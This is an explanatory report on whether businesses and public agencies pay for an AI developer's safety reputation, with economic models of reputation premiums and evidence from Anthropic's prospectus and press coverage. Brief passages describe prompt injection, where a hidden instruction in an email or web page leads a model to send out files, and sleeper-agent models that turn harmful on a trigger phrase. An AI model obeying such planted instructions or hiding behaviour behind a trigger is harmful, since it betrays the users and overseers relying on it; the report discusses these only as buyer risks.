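# Do enterprise and government customers pay for an AI developer's safety reputation?

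## What buyers of AI models buy, and what paying for a reputation would mean

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. Many also publish research on preventing those models from causing harm, and make public commitments about how they will handle dangerous ones. A developer's safety reputation is what buyers believe about how seriously it does this work, beyond what any contract promises. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, has tied its name to safety more closely than its rivals have. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing, says that the company's legal structure reflects a commitment to AI safety and responsibility. Anthropic earns most of its money from businesses. It matters beyond Anthropic whether those businesses, and the public agencies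 that buy the same models, reward the safety record or only the product, because a developer that earns money by being careful has a reason to stay careful when competition gets harder.

### How the models reach an organisation

The simplest way to buy a model is through a contract with its developer. Anthropic's plan for whole workforces offers central control over who can use Claude, tools for auditing that use, and a choice of how long Anthropic keeps the data, according to its sales page, *Claude Enterprise*. Software teams more often connect their own programs to a model through a programming interface and pay by the token, a fragment of a word that the model reads or writes. Payment by use made up roughly 80% of Anthropic's $16.28 billion revenue in the first half of 2026, according to Herrera and Kahn (2026) in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*.

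Much of this business goes through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which sell Claude to customers of their cloud services, the rented computing on which many firms already run their software. The cloud company bills the customer, keeps a fee and passes the rest to Anthropic. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*, these sales brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) estimates the fee at about 16 cents per dollar of cloud sales in 2025. Anthropic says it pays the fee because the cloud companies have vast sales networks and already serve the customers it wants.

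Buyers have their own reasons to go through a reseller. They keep the security settings and compliance certifications they already have, as The Next Web pointed out when Amazon began to sell OpenAI's models. They may also want a barrier between themselves and the developer. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, runs the models in accounts that the models' developers cannot enter, so the developers do not see customers' prompts or the answers. Security analysts at Securosis called this arrangement the reason regulated firms and European organisations bought through Amazon at all, in a June 2026 post attacking Amazon for departing from it. A developer's safety policy can still reach the customer through the reseller. AWS's *Data retention* describes a condition that Anthropic imposes for its Claude Fable models, under which Amazon must keep prompts and answers for up to 30 days and may have staff review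 them, though it does not pass them on to Anthropic.

Some organisations get a frontier model without choosing its developer. In January 2026 Microsoft began turning Claude on by default in Copilot, its assistant for office software, for most commercial customers outside the European Union, the European Free Trade Association and the United Kingdom. Microsoft's contract and data terms apply, and Anthropic is a subprocessor, handling customers' data on Microsoft's behalf. Employees at such a firm may use Claude every day without anyone there having formed a view of Anthropic. This revenue is therefore weak evidence of what end customers think of the developer, whatever Microsoft thought when it chose Anthropic.

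Where an organisation does choose, many people take part. The research firm Forrester surveyed nearly 18,000 business buyers for *The State Of Business Buying* and found that an average purchase involved 13 people inside the organisation and nine outside it. Purchases with generative AI features had buying groups of 14, twice as large as those for purchases without them. The survey covers business purchases in general, so it gives only a rough idea of how firms buy AI models. Typically the future users try the model on their own work, security staff ask where the data goes, and lawyers read the terms on liability. Procurement staff, who run the formal purchase, had a say in the final decision in 53% of cases.

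Buyers rely heavily on trials. More than 60% used one, including 78% of those who made purchases of $10 million or more (Forrester, 2026). A buyer can learn from a trial how well a model does a task, but almost nothing about what the developer would do with a dangerous model. The more a purchase depends on trials, then, the less room there is for reputation to influence it. But a pilot of a few weeks will probably also miss rare failures, and a buyer who worries about those has little to go on except the developer's record.

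### Developer-level safety work and product-level assurance

Developer-level safety work concerns the company and all its models. It includes alignment research (how to make models do what people intend), published safety policies, risk reports, and restraint in releasing new models. Product-level assurance is a checkable promise about the service a customer buys, such as a security certificate, a contract term on data handling, or an indemnity (a promise to cover certain losses).

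Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a clear case of developer-level work. It sets out how Anthropic intends to assess and reduce potentially catastrophic risks from its models. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, calls the 2023 original the first framework of its kind from any company. Anthropic has revised the policy many times since, most recently in version 3.4 (*Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026). It makes these revisions on its own authority, and a bank that uses Claude to summarise loan files does not sign the policy.

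The bank does sign the commercial terms, which bar Anthropic from training its models on the customer's content and give the customer ownership of what the model produces. If Anthropic broke these terms, the bank would have a legal claim, and its lawyers can cite them when a regulator asks. Sellers blur the two categories. Anthropic's enterprise page, for example, has a heading about responsible AI, but the questions listed under it are about the product, such as where data is stored, who can access it, how the customer audits use and what happens when a model changes.

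Resistance to malicious prompts is harder to classify. An attacker hides an instruction in an email or on a web page, and the model reads it while doing a customer's work and follows it, perhaps by sending out files it shouldn't. The developer builds resistance through research and training, often done by the same teams that work on safety more broadly. But the customer suffers the harm, and can measure the resistance before signing by attacking the model with its own test prompts. A buyer who pays for a low measured failure rate is paying for the product, while one who skips the test because the developer is known for caution is relying on its reputation.

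A published report on a model's risks is also borderline, but for a different reason. It is about the developer, yet a buyer's risk team can file it as evidence, much as it files a certificate. Anthropic's reports, for example, cover dangers from its models as a whole, and in April 2026 Anthropic authorised its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, to request outside review of them. GovAI counts 11 other companies with similar safety frameworks and traces parts of the law in California, New York and the European Union to those frameworks. Once the law requires every large developer to publish such a document, having one no longer sets a developer apart, and only a buyer who compares the contents could reward the better one. How much buyers gain from documents that suppliers write about themselves is an open question. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026)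 draws on interviews with public agencies about this, in which researchers asked staff how long it would take to assess a vendor properly from its own fact sheet.

### Four ways to pay for a reputation

The most literal way to pay for a reputation is a price premium, the extra a buyer pays one supplier over another for an equally capable product. Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, explained why such premiums exist where buyers cannot see quality before they buy. A seller in such a market can cut quality, keep the savings and leave before buyers notice. A price above cost gives the seller profits to lose if it does this, and repays what it spent building its reputation.

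Suppose a seller sells one unit a year, careful work costs $10 a unit, careless work costs $6, and buyers notice carelessness after a year and leave for good. The careless seller gains $4 once and gives up the premium in every later year. At 10% interest, 40 cents a year forever is worth $4 today, so any premium above 40 cents keeps the seller careful. If buyers need five years to notice, the premium has to exceed about $2.44. Lapses in a developer's safety work might take that long to come to light, so the premium would have to be large. Some lapses would harm outsiders and never the customer, who would then have no selfish reason to pay a premium to prevent them.

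Any premium for AI models would be hard to see because list prices do not reveal what large customers pay. *Anthropic joins OpenAI in going after business customers* (Lazzaro, 2024) reported that Anthropic set the price of its enterprise plan separately for each company when it launched the plan in 2024. Anthropic now also offers lower token rates to customers who commit to a minimum spend over several years.

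A reputation can also bring in more contracts at the same price. *Reputation and Product Quality* (Rogerson, 1983) models buyers who judge quality imperfectly even after using the product. Good firms end up with more customers because fewer leave dissatisfied and word of mouth brings in others. If AI buyers behave this way, the whole reward for a good reputation would be extra customers, and a comparison of prices would not show it.

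Eligibility means being allowed to compete for a contract. Early in 2026 Microsoft left Claude out of its cloud services for US government customers because Claude lacked FedRAMP certification, the federal security approval for cloud products, for those services. More alignment research would not have changed that. Eligibility conditions usually apply to the product, and a reputation for safety helps meet them only where the rules allow for it or the officials who apply them consider it.

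The last way customers can pay for a reputation is by staying after a failure. A customer who believes a developer is careful may treat a data leak or a harmful answer as bad luck, where it would have dropped a supplier it trusted less. If Anthropic's customers were disloyal, this would show fairly quickly, because many of them can reduce their use or leave with limited or no notice. But a growing number of deals are fixed for several years, and a customer who cannot leave looks the same as a loyal one. General retention figures don't help much either, because this kind of loyalty is visible only after something has gone wrong. PitchBook (2026), an investment research firm, estimated Anthropic's net revenue retention at 140%, which means that existing customers spent 40% more than a year earlier, but one would expect that from a product that works.

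### The problem of attribution

Anthropic's sales alone cannot show whether customers pay for a safety reputation, because Anthropic has both the strongest reputation for safety and, at times, some of the best products. According to PitchBook, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 69.2% in June 2026 on SWE-bench Pro, a test of programming ability, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 58.6%. Newer models have since replaced both, but at the time, a firm that wanted the best coding model and a firm that wanted the most careful developer could well have both chosen Anthropic. Its market share would include both firms without showing why either one bought.

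Convenience also affects which models customers buy. OpenAI put its models on Amazon's cloud in April 2026, a day after it announced a revised deal with Microsoft in which it gave up some revenue for the freedom to do so. Axios' *OpenAI to make its models available via Amazon's servers* (2026) interprets the move as a bet that more businesses will buy a model if their existing cloud provider sells it. Safety work may also improve the product, such as by making a model follow instructions more reliably. A customer who pays for that reliability rewards the research without caring about, or even knowing of, the developer's reputation.

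A developer's slowdown is as hard to explain as its success. Anthropic's revenue grew 45% in the third quarter of 2026, which was slow by its own standards. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz blamed models that were weaker than OpenAI's and problems with data retention for Claude Fable. He expected a recovery because he thought the newer Claude Opus 5.5 was again the best model available. This is one commentator's judgement, and he didn't measure the effect of each cause separately. If he is right, sales followed model quality, and data retention, a safety measure, may have reduced them.

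The cleanest evidence would come from a change in a developer's reputation while its product stayed the same. For example, a developer might weaken a safety commitment, or a well-known researcher might resign in protest, with no change to the model or its price. If customers pay by use, their reaction could show up within weeks. It would also help to see how many customers leave when a rival releases a better model and no developer's reputation changes. Researchers can also ask buyers to choose between imaginary suppliers whose safety record, price and performance vary at random, although the buyers aren't spending real money. For public agencies, researchers can check whether the written award criteria give points for a developer's conduct.

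Competing products seldom differ only in their developers' safety reputations. Lazzaro found the enterprise plans of Anthropic and OpenAI about the same in 2024, and wondered whether customers would switch to Anthropic because of its reputation for a safer approach. But Anthropic's plan could also take in more than twice as much text at once, so customers might have switched for that reason instead.

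There are three main views of what the evidence will show. The first is that a safety reputation wins customers, because a buyer who cannot inspect a model treats the developer's record as a sign of how the model will behave. The second is that customers are indifferent to it and pay for performance, price and promises they can enforce. The third is that a safety stance puts some customers off, as in the dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War over autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, which the Washington Examiner describes in *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*.

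## The case that a safety reputation wins customers

A bank that wants an AI model to answer its customers' questions can't count on a trial to reveal rare failures, and its lawyers can't write a contract that covers every failure because nobody can list them all in advance. The bank therefore needs other evidence of how the model will behave, such as the developer's record of funding safety research, disclosing risks and holding back releases. A developer that spends money on these things voluntarily is probably also careful in work the bank can't see. A cautious bank will therefore prefer that developer to an equally capable rival that has done less of this, and may pay it more.

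Each step of this argument could fail while the others hold. The bank might find a better way to test the model, dismiss the record as advertising, or never look at it.

### Who makes the argument

Anthropic's own leaders most often make the case that a safety reputation wins customers, and they profit if customers believe it. Kahn (2025) reported in *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'* that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, sees "synergies" between the company's safety research and building models that appeal to businesses. "Businesses value trust and reliability," he said. According to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025), he thinks businesses want models that people can easily control and understand, and that the world needs the same kind of model to avoid disaster. If he is right, a developer seldom has to choose between making its models safe and selling them.

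Amodei also thinks selling to businesses gives a developer better incentives than selling to consumers. He told Kahn that consumer companies tend to end up selling their users' attention to advertisers, so they gain from making products addictive. This claim is about how customers influence a developer, and it could be true even if no customer ever chose Anthropic for its reputation.

Kate Jensen, who ran sales before she took charge of Anthropic's business in the Americas, talks less about safety as such. She says many customers prefer Claude because they trust it to work. Her test is "Does the model do what you asked it to do?", and she thinks passing it shouldn't distinguish one supplier from another, but for now does. Irina Ghose, who heads Anthropic in India, told an Amazon cloud conference in April 2026 that "trust trumps everything else", according to Business Standard. She counted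 honesty, extended thinking and the protection of customers' data among the principles behind safety, though a developer could promise to protect data without doing any alignment research.

Even the people setting prices were unsure whether a safety reputation let them charge more. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told Kahn that the whole industry was still working out what to charge.

VentureBeat went further than Anthropic itself does, arguing around the end of 2025 that businesses had moved to Claude because it was more predictable, not because it was smarter. It attributed the predictability to safety work. Anthropic's 153-page report on Claude Opus 4.5 gave success rates for attackers who could try 200 times, while OpenAI's 60-page report on GPT-5 covered single attempts. Testing repeated attempts is more informative for a buyer, since someone attacking a bank's chatbot won't stop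 after one try. But the comparison doesn't show that buyers read the reports, or that the testing made Claude more predictable. VentureBeat's example of unpredictability was a Klick Health executive's complaint that GPT-5.2 wrote more mechanically than the model before it, which is a matter of style. The article's market share figures came from Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic.

Customers have also given safety as a reason for their choice. Don Permezel of nCino, which makes software for banks, comes closest to making the argument as its proponents do. He said that one of the first things his team asked about each provider was its policy on trust and security, and that Anthropic seemed ahead of its competitors there. He also praised the model's performance. His comments appear in *Your partner in safer, more responsible AI*, an Anthropic sales sheet from the time of Claude 3.5 Sonnet,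 so Anthropic chose whom to quote. An engineering director at Palo Alto Networks, a cybersecurity company, similarly told VentureBeat that Anthropic's staff brought up security in every meeting.

Nick Johnston's account is more useful because it concerns regulated firms that Anthropic didn't select. Johnston, who manages technology partnerships at the business software company Salesforce, told Kahn that Salesforce's customers, especially in finance and health care, pushed it towards a closer relationship with Anthropic because they felt the model was more secure. His account is second-hand and comes from a business partner of Anthropic. It also doesn't establish what the customers based their impression on. Kahn adds that independent safety benchmarks support that impression, so some customers may have relied on the scores rather than on Anthropic's reputation.

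### Quality that buyers cannot judge

Economists classify goods by when a buyer can judge their quality. A shopper can see the colour of a shirt before paying, and can judge a tin of fish after eating it. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added a third category, credence qualities, which the buyer cannot easily judge even after use. The paper's example was the removal of an appendix. The patient recovers in much the same way whether or not the appendix was diseased, and so never learns whether the operation was necessary.

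A buyer can look up an AI model's price and can learn by using it how well it summarises a loan file. It is harder to learn whether the model would send confidential documents to a stranger under some unusual sequence of instructions, because the buyer could use it for years without meeting that sequence.

A trial reveals little about rare failures. Suppose a model makes a serious error once in 100,000 tasks. A trial of 10,000 tasks then has about a 90% chance of showing no serious errors. A rival model that is ten times safer would have a 99% chance, so the buyer would probably see no serious errors from either. If the buyer then ran a million tasks a year, it should expect about ten serious errors a year from the first model and one from the second.

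Anthropic's sales sheet uses the company's own research to make this point to customers. It cites, for example, work on "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until they meet a particular phrase and then switch to harmful behaviour. An ordinary trial would not detect such a model. But Anthropic's researchers planted the triggers on purpose, so the work shows that such a flaw is possible without showing that any model on sale has one.

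The developer may not know about a flaw either. Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that it may discover some of a model's capabilities only after release, and may then have to withdraw or retrain the model at significant expense, according to The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*. It also warns that models that help build their successors could pass on flaws that are "difficult to detect or remediate", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

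These warnings support the claim that contracts can't cover everything. A contract can set out where data is stored and who pays if the service goes down, but it can't describe a failure that neither side has thought of. After an unusual failure, the customer may also struggle to prove that the model caused it and not the customer's own instructions. Courts still offer some protection, and Anthropic tells investors that it could face lawsuits over harm from its models, but winning damages will not restore a bank's customers' trust.

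All this gives buyers reason to want information about hidden quality, but the developer's reputation may not be the best source. Outside testers can run millions of tasks where one buyer runs thousands, and once they can measure a quality, buyers no longer need to rely on reputation to judge it.

### When a safety record is evidence of care

Any company can announce that it cares about safety. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, worked out when an action is better evidence than an announcement. In his model, employers cannot tell able workers from less able ones. Able workers are worth 2 to an employer and the others are worth 1. A year of education costs a less able worker 1, in effort and money, and an able worker half as much. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with a year and a half of education and 1 to everyone else. That education raises a worker's pay by 1 but costs a less able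 worker 1.5 and an able worker 0.75, so only the able workers get it. Employers can then identify them by their education, even if it has taught them nothing.

Employers could tell the two workers apart by their education only because it cost one of them less than the other. If it had cost both workers 0.75, both would have bought it and employers would have learned nothing. A safety record is therefore good evidence of care only if building it costs a careful developer less than a careless one.

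There are two reasons to think a safety reputation wins customers. The first is that researchers who worry about AI want to work where others share the worry, so a careless company would have to pay the same people more for the same work. *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές*, an article on the Greek business site newmoney, reports that in the prospectus, Anthropic's founders call devotion to the mission a key competitive advantage, partly because it attracts talent. The second is that honest disclosure does a company the least harm when it has little to hide. This reason holds only if the disclosure is honest, and developers write most of these reports themselves.

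Published research is still a weak signal of commitment to safety, because it also brings recruits and prestige to an insincere company. Restraint is a stronger signal because the company gives up more. Mint's *The dark horse of AI labs* reported that in mid-2025 Anthropic kept testing for safety when competitors were about to ship. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* reported that, according to the prospectus, Anthropic had delayed training a powerful model over security concerns.

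Enforcing its rules could also cost Anthropic revenue. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026) reported that customers Anthropic had identified as breaking its usage policies or commercial terms brought in 5% to 7% of its revenue. Based on revenue in the first half of 2026, that share would be $0.8 billion to $1.1 billion for those six months. But the figure includes breaches of commercial terms, which any seller would enforce, so only part of it is revenue Anthropic might give up for safety.

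Dario Amodei answered a critic, Nathan Calvin, with a list of Anthropic's costly choices, including delaying a model called Mythos, filtering biological content aggressively, refusing to sell to companies based in China and giving 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that these choices came at substantial cost, but he thinks other legitimate considerations forced several of them. A forced choice is poor evidence of care, since a careless company in the same position would have made it too. Calvin lists actions that point the other way, including Anthropic's decision to drop its commitments to slow down or stop on its own. A buyer would have to weigh one list against the other, and few procurement departments seem likely to do so.

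Apple shows that a criticized stand can eventually become part of a company's brand. After a mass shooting in San Bernardino in 2015, a judge ordered Apple to help investigators get into an attacker's iPhone, and Apple refused. Eadicicco and Goldman (2026), in *What the Anthropic AI safety saga is really all about*, recall that the refusal drew heavy criticism at first but that privacy later became synonymous with Apple's brand. They compare this to Anthropic, which they say has worked hard to tell customers "We're the good guys". The parallel is imperfect because Apple was protecting the privacy of its own customers, while much of Anthropic's work, such as making it harder for a terrorist to get help with a weapon, protects people who may never use Claude. A bank can take such work as a sign of Anthropic's character, but it doesn't benefit as directly as Apple's customers did.

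### What keeps a careful developer careful

A developer with a good safety record could still cut back on safety until somebody noticed. In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, Klein and Leffler (1981) studied sales in which no court enforces quality. They treated the seller's future profit as a bond that the seller forfeits if it cheats. Shapiro's reputation premium is such a bond, and he derived how large it has to be.

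Let c_H be the cost of producing one unit of high quality, c_L the cost of producing one of low quality, p the price and r the interest rate per period. An honest seller earns p − c_H on each unit. A cheat charges the same price and saves c_H − c_L, but buyers find out after one period and never return. The cheat therefore loses a profit of p − c_H in every later period, and a permanent income of that size is worth (p − c_H)/r today. Honesty pays if this loss is at least as large as the saving:

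(p − c_H)/r ≥ c_H − c_L

Rearranging gives the lowest price that keeps the seller honest:

p ≥ c_H + r(c_H − c_L)

If a high-quality product costs 10 to make, a low-quality one costs 8, and the interest rate is 10%, buyers must pay at least 10.2 to secure high quality, or 2% more than the high-quality product costs to make.

If cheating stays hidden for n periods, the cheat keeps the saving for n periods before losing any profit. The delay also makes the lost profit worth less today. The same comparison gives the same formula, with (1 + r)^n − 1 in place of r. For five periods, that term is 1.1^5 − 1, or 0.61, and the price rises to about 11.2.

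| Periods before buyers find out | Value that replaces r | Lowest price that keeps the seller honest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.10 | 10.2 |
| 5 | 0.61 | 11.2 |
| 10 | 1.59 | 13.2 |
| 20 | 5.73 | 21.5 |

Whether cheating is discovered may also depend on luck. If a seller who cheats has a probability q of being exposed in each period, r in the original formula becomes r/q. The price needed to deter cheating therefore rises as q falls, and no price is high enough if cheating is never exposed. When q is one in ten, the price has to be 12. When q is one in a hundred, it has to be 30, which is three times what high quality costs and probably more than customers would pay.

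For AI, the formula gives different results for two kinds of safety work. When a model ignores instructions or invents facts, users notice within days, so a very small premium, or just the hope of repeat business, is enough to make the developer fix the problem. A developer that skimps on checking whether its models hide their intentions may not be found out for years, so a premium of ordinary size would not deter it. Commercial reputation therefore gives developers the strongest incentive to do the safety work that customers would have insisted on anyway.

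Growth strengthens this argument. If sales are rising, a company that cheats gives up more profit than the formula assumes, so a smaller premium is enough to deter it. Anthropic reported in its prospectus that existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year earlier, according to The Indian Express. Losing such a customer would forfeit far more than its current bill. Safety research is also largely a fixed cost. A thousand researchers cost the same whether the company has a hundred customers or a million, so the saving from dismissing them shrinks relative to sales as the company grows. Delaying a better model, however, costs more as the number of customers waiting for it rises.

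Competition can undo the effect of growth. A developer that expects to lose its market unless it moves fast has less reason to protect profits it may never earn. In the formula, this is equivalent to a higher interest rate. Raising the rate to 50% increases the price in the one-period example from 10.2 to 11. Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic believes it will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI.

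Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is another safeguard that doesn't depend on price. According to Anthropic, the trustees would not gain personally if the company cut corners, and they can elect a majority of the board. But Mowshowitz points out that the founders and employees can overrule the trust if they vote together, which a buyer relying on the trust would need to know.

### What Anthropic told investors about safety and its brand

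If Anthropic's reputation is a bond, the company should expect to lose money when that reputation suffers. Anthropic says in its prospectus that failing to manage safety risks could harm its brand, business and results, according to NDTV Profit's account of the document. It adds that it regularly has to judge whether a model is safe enough to release, and cannot guarantee that it will judge correctly.

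Anthropic also expects that government measures against it could worsen existing and prospective customers' opinion of it, whatever the outcome, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*. Customers might object to its positions on political and social questions, or to its failure to take one. Anthropic could also suffer from other developers' carelessness. According to a passage quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic’s IPO pitch embraces AI’s promise and peril*, misaligned systems could erode the trust on which economic life depends. Buyers frightened by a rival's accident might avoid AI models in general, including those from careful developers.

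Such warnings are weak evidence. Companies going public commonly list every risk they can think of, as the finance professor Jay Ritter told CBS News, partly so that investors can't later complain that they weren't warned. Anthropic's brand could suffer even if customers don't pay for it now.

The mission is also prominent in the prospectus. A sceptical Los Angeles Times column, *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), counted 42 uses of the phrase "Company Purpose" in its 318 pages and noted a statement that Anthropic cannot assure investors it will achieve that purpose. But the competitive advantage the founders claim for the mission, according to newmoney, is in hiring and in keeping the company focused. In the explanation quoted by The New Republic, Anthropic wins whole organisations through people who are persuaded by trying Claude for themselves and then "become advocates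 within their organizations".

Mowshowitz thinks that in its prospectus Anthropic plays down how much it is willing to give up for safety. If so, it apparently judged that investors would rather not hear about those sacrifices. Investors aren't customers, but they care about what customers will pay for, and a company convinced that restraint helps sell its product would have had a reason to tell them.

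### From wanting models that behave to rewarding alignment research

Jensen's customers want a model that does what they ask, and they can pay for that without caring about the research behind it. Proponents of the argument say this demand still rewards alignment research, because the research produces that behaviour.

Some safety research plainly improves the product, since Jensen is selling a model that follows people's intentions. Constitutional AI, a technique Anthropic pioneered, trains a model on a written set of principles, and Kahn credits it with some of Claude's better performance. VentureBeat argues that the tools Anthropic uses to look inside its models for signs of deception also catch inconsistent behaviour. The sales sheet lists the commercial benefits as fewer public relations crises, less downtime and a lower chance of fines.

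Other safety work doesn't improve the product for paying customers. Anthropic removes papers on dangerous viruses from Claude's training data, and its team that investigates suspicious users caught Chinese hackers using Claude against infrastructure in Vietnam. Neither these measures nor most of the choices on Amodei's list make Claude better at processing a firm's invoices. The reply covers the research that improves the product, but leaves out much of what makes Anthropic's reputation distinctive.

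Even useful research may not win customers for the developer that publishes it, because rivals can read it too. When Anthropic wrote Claude's constitution, for example, it drew on rules that Google DeepMind had published for one of its chatbots. A buyer can therefore benefit from one developer's research while using another developer's model.

Another difficulty is how buyers learn that the research has worked. GitLab, which makes tools for programmers, reported that Claude stood out for avoiding "distracting, unsafe, or deceptive behaviors", and both the sales sheet and VentureBeat cite this as evidence for the argument. But GitLab learned this by testing several models, and would have reached the same conclusion about a developer it had never heard of. Buyers can reward good behaviour directly if they can measure it; otherwise they have to trust that the research produced any.

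If the developer with the strongest safety record also does best on everything the buyer can measure, the buyer still has some reason to expect it to do better on what they can't measure. Salesforce's customers in finance and health care may have reasoned this way. But this makes the value of the reputation depend on the test results, and Kahn, under a headline crediting safety with Anthropic's success, writes that Claude has won business customers largely by performing better at the tasks they care about. The inference is properly tested when a rival with a weaker safety record matches its performance on those tasks, because the buyer then has only the safety record to go on.

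## The case that customers are indifferent to a safety reputation, or put off by it

A bank that finds two models equally good in its own tests may ignore the developers' safety records and take the cheaper one. The indifference view holds that most buyers do the same, choosing on capability, price and assurances about the product itself. The aversion view holds that the bank may count a good safety record against a developer, because a company that takes safety seriously will sometimes refuse a customer's requests, monitor what the customer does with the model or withhold a better model.

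### Whether contracts cover what a buyer needs

One argument for indifference is that buyers can write what they need into a contract or have an outside body certify it. A bank, for example, can ask for encryption and an auditor's certificate to guard against leaks, ask for refunds if there are outages, and check the model's answers before any customer sees them. TechTarget's *What CIOs can learn from Anthropic's safety pullback* describes vendors' safety commitments as a signal of intent, not a guarantee of what a model will produce. In the same article, Dion Hinchliffe, an analyst at Futurum Research, tells firms to run their own guardrails, audits and monitoring whichever developer they use. A firm that does so has less reason to care who built the model.

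Bret Greenstein of the consultancy West Monroe, who has moved clients between ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, told TechTarget that the three are about equivalent for most users. In his experience, the choice depends on cost, change management and risk. His account mostly suggests that customers are indifferent to a safety reputation, but "risk" could include a developer's safety record, and he adds that executives worry about choices that "could blow up on them later".

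Events in 2026 showed that a contract can leave a lot out. On 12 June the US government applied export controls to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, three days after their release. Anthropic had to keep foreign nationals out and could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Some American organisations got Mythos 5 back in late June, but Fable 5 did not return until 1 July. A refund would not have kept a customer's software running. For these models, a new retention rule also overrode the bans on storing prompts that some customers had negotiated. Buyers can't foresee every such event, so they have reason to ask how a developer behaves when one comes, but Anthropic's reputation for caution did not spare its customers the suspension.

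Limits on liability leave the buyer exposed even to failures that the contract covers. Suppose a bank spends $2 million a year on a model and the contract caps the developer's liability at that amount. If a bad failure cost the bank $50 million, it would bear $48 million of the loss. Cutting the yearly chance of such a failure by one percentage point is then worth $480,000 a year to the bank, almost a quarter of its bill, and it could sensibly pay some of that for a more careful developer. A defender of the indifference view would answer that the bank can cut the same risk by restricting what the model may do. The example also concerns a failure in the bank's own work, so it gives the bank no reason to pay for research on catastrophes.

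### Who gains when a developer prevents a catastrophe

Suppose a developer's research cuts by 0.1 percentage points the chance of a harm that would cost society $100 billion. The research is worth $100 million to society. A buyer that would bear one part in 100,000 of the harm would lose $1 million, so the research is worth $1,000 to that buyer. If the buyer spends $5 million a year on the model, it should be willing to pay 0.02% more.

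If the developer has 10,000 customers like this one, they would together bear a tenth of the harm and gain $10 million from the research. If the research cost $20 million, society would gain far more than that, but the developer would lose money even if every customer handed over its entire gain. No customer has a selfish reason to do so, because each benefits from the lower risk whether it buys from this developer, a rival or nobody. A purchase lowers the buyer's risk only by making the research more likely. If one purchase raised that likelihood by a percentage point, which is a generous assumption, that increase would be worth $10 to the buyer.

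An accident at one AI developer could frighten buyers away from all of them, so Anthropic's spending on preventing accidents also protects its rivals' sales. Anthropic warned investors that the rest of the industry may not adopt similar safety measures, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. If it doesn't, a customer who pays a careful developer would still be exposed to the risks that careless ones create.

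The best reply is that some buyers bear much more of the harm. A bank big enough to bear 1% of it would gain $1 million from the research. A government that counted its citizens' losses as its own might gain most of the $100 million, though an official buying software for one agency probably has no budget for that. Harm may also fall hardest on the firm whose account the attacker used, and in a major cyberattack that firm could lose far more than its one part in 100,000. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that some of the misuse the company has seen involved business customers' stolen credentials. The argument for indifference is therefore weaker for a few large or exposed buyers, but it holds for most.

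A company might also care about the other $99,999,000. Jerry Shu, technology chief at the software company Daylit, told TechTarget that firms can now choose models "aligned with their own values". The calculation leaves out such motives and can't be used to estimate how common they are.

A developer may also do the research without being paid for it. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic has a legal duty to balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects. If it funds the research for that reason, society benefits, but customers have not rewarded Anthropic for doing it.

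### What further safety work earns

Suppose a hospital will accept any model that makes a serious error in fewer than one in 10,000 tasks. Three developers offer models with rates of one in 20,000, one in 50,000 and one in a million. All three qualify, so the hospital chooses on price and performance, and the developer with the lowest error rate earns nothing for its extra work. On the indifference view, the leading developers are all in this position because each already meets the standard that most buyers set.

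Low switching costs would make customers' indifference to safety worse for a developer that spends more on safety than its rivals. In the payments company Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption*, its economist Ara Kharazian calls the cost of switching between Anthropic's and OpenAI's models "minimal". He lists three threats to Anthropic's lead, none of which concerns safety: its incentive to sell customers expensive models, its outages and usage limits, and changes that raise customers' costs. A large part of Anthropic's sales could move quickly, because two customers without long-term contracts brought in nearly a quarter of its revenue in 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026).

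Anthropic's statements to investors fit this view fairly well. According to Axadle's *Anthropic Warns AI May Pose Existential Risks to Humanity in IPO Filing*, the company calls its safety programmes "resource-intensive" and acknowledges that their financial returns are uncertain. It is more definite that releasing new models drives customer demand. In a sample week in July, it used roughly 6% of its AI research computing power for safety. That share is hard to interpret, since some safety work needs staff more than computers.

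But customers' safety requirements can rise. A firm that lets a model draft emails needs less assurance than one that lets it move money. As customers hand over riskier work, a developer that seemed needlessly careful may become the only one that qualifies. That advantage would last until rivals caught up, which may not take long. The Los Angeles Times reported that in late September 2026 OpenAI also held back a new model after it did poorly in safety evaluations.

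A buyer that expects to stay with a developer for years also has to think about how the developer will behave later. Hinchliffe told TechTarget that technology chiefs want vendors whose principles survive political pressure, because business AI is "a decade-long bet". Greenstein has found it easy to replace a model that a firm's own software calls, but much harder to replace the tools that employees use directly. Developers' principles should therefore matter more to a firm with thousands of programmers on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Forrester's *Anthropic's Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* advises buyers to resist long contracts and consider using several models. A firm that takes this advice commits for a much shorter time, and needs to know less about the developer's character.

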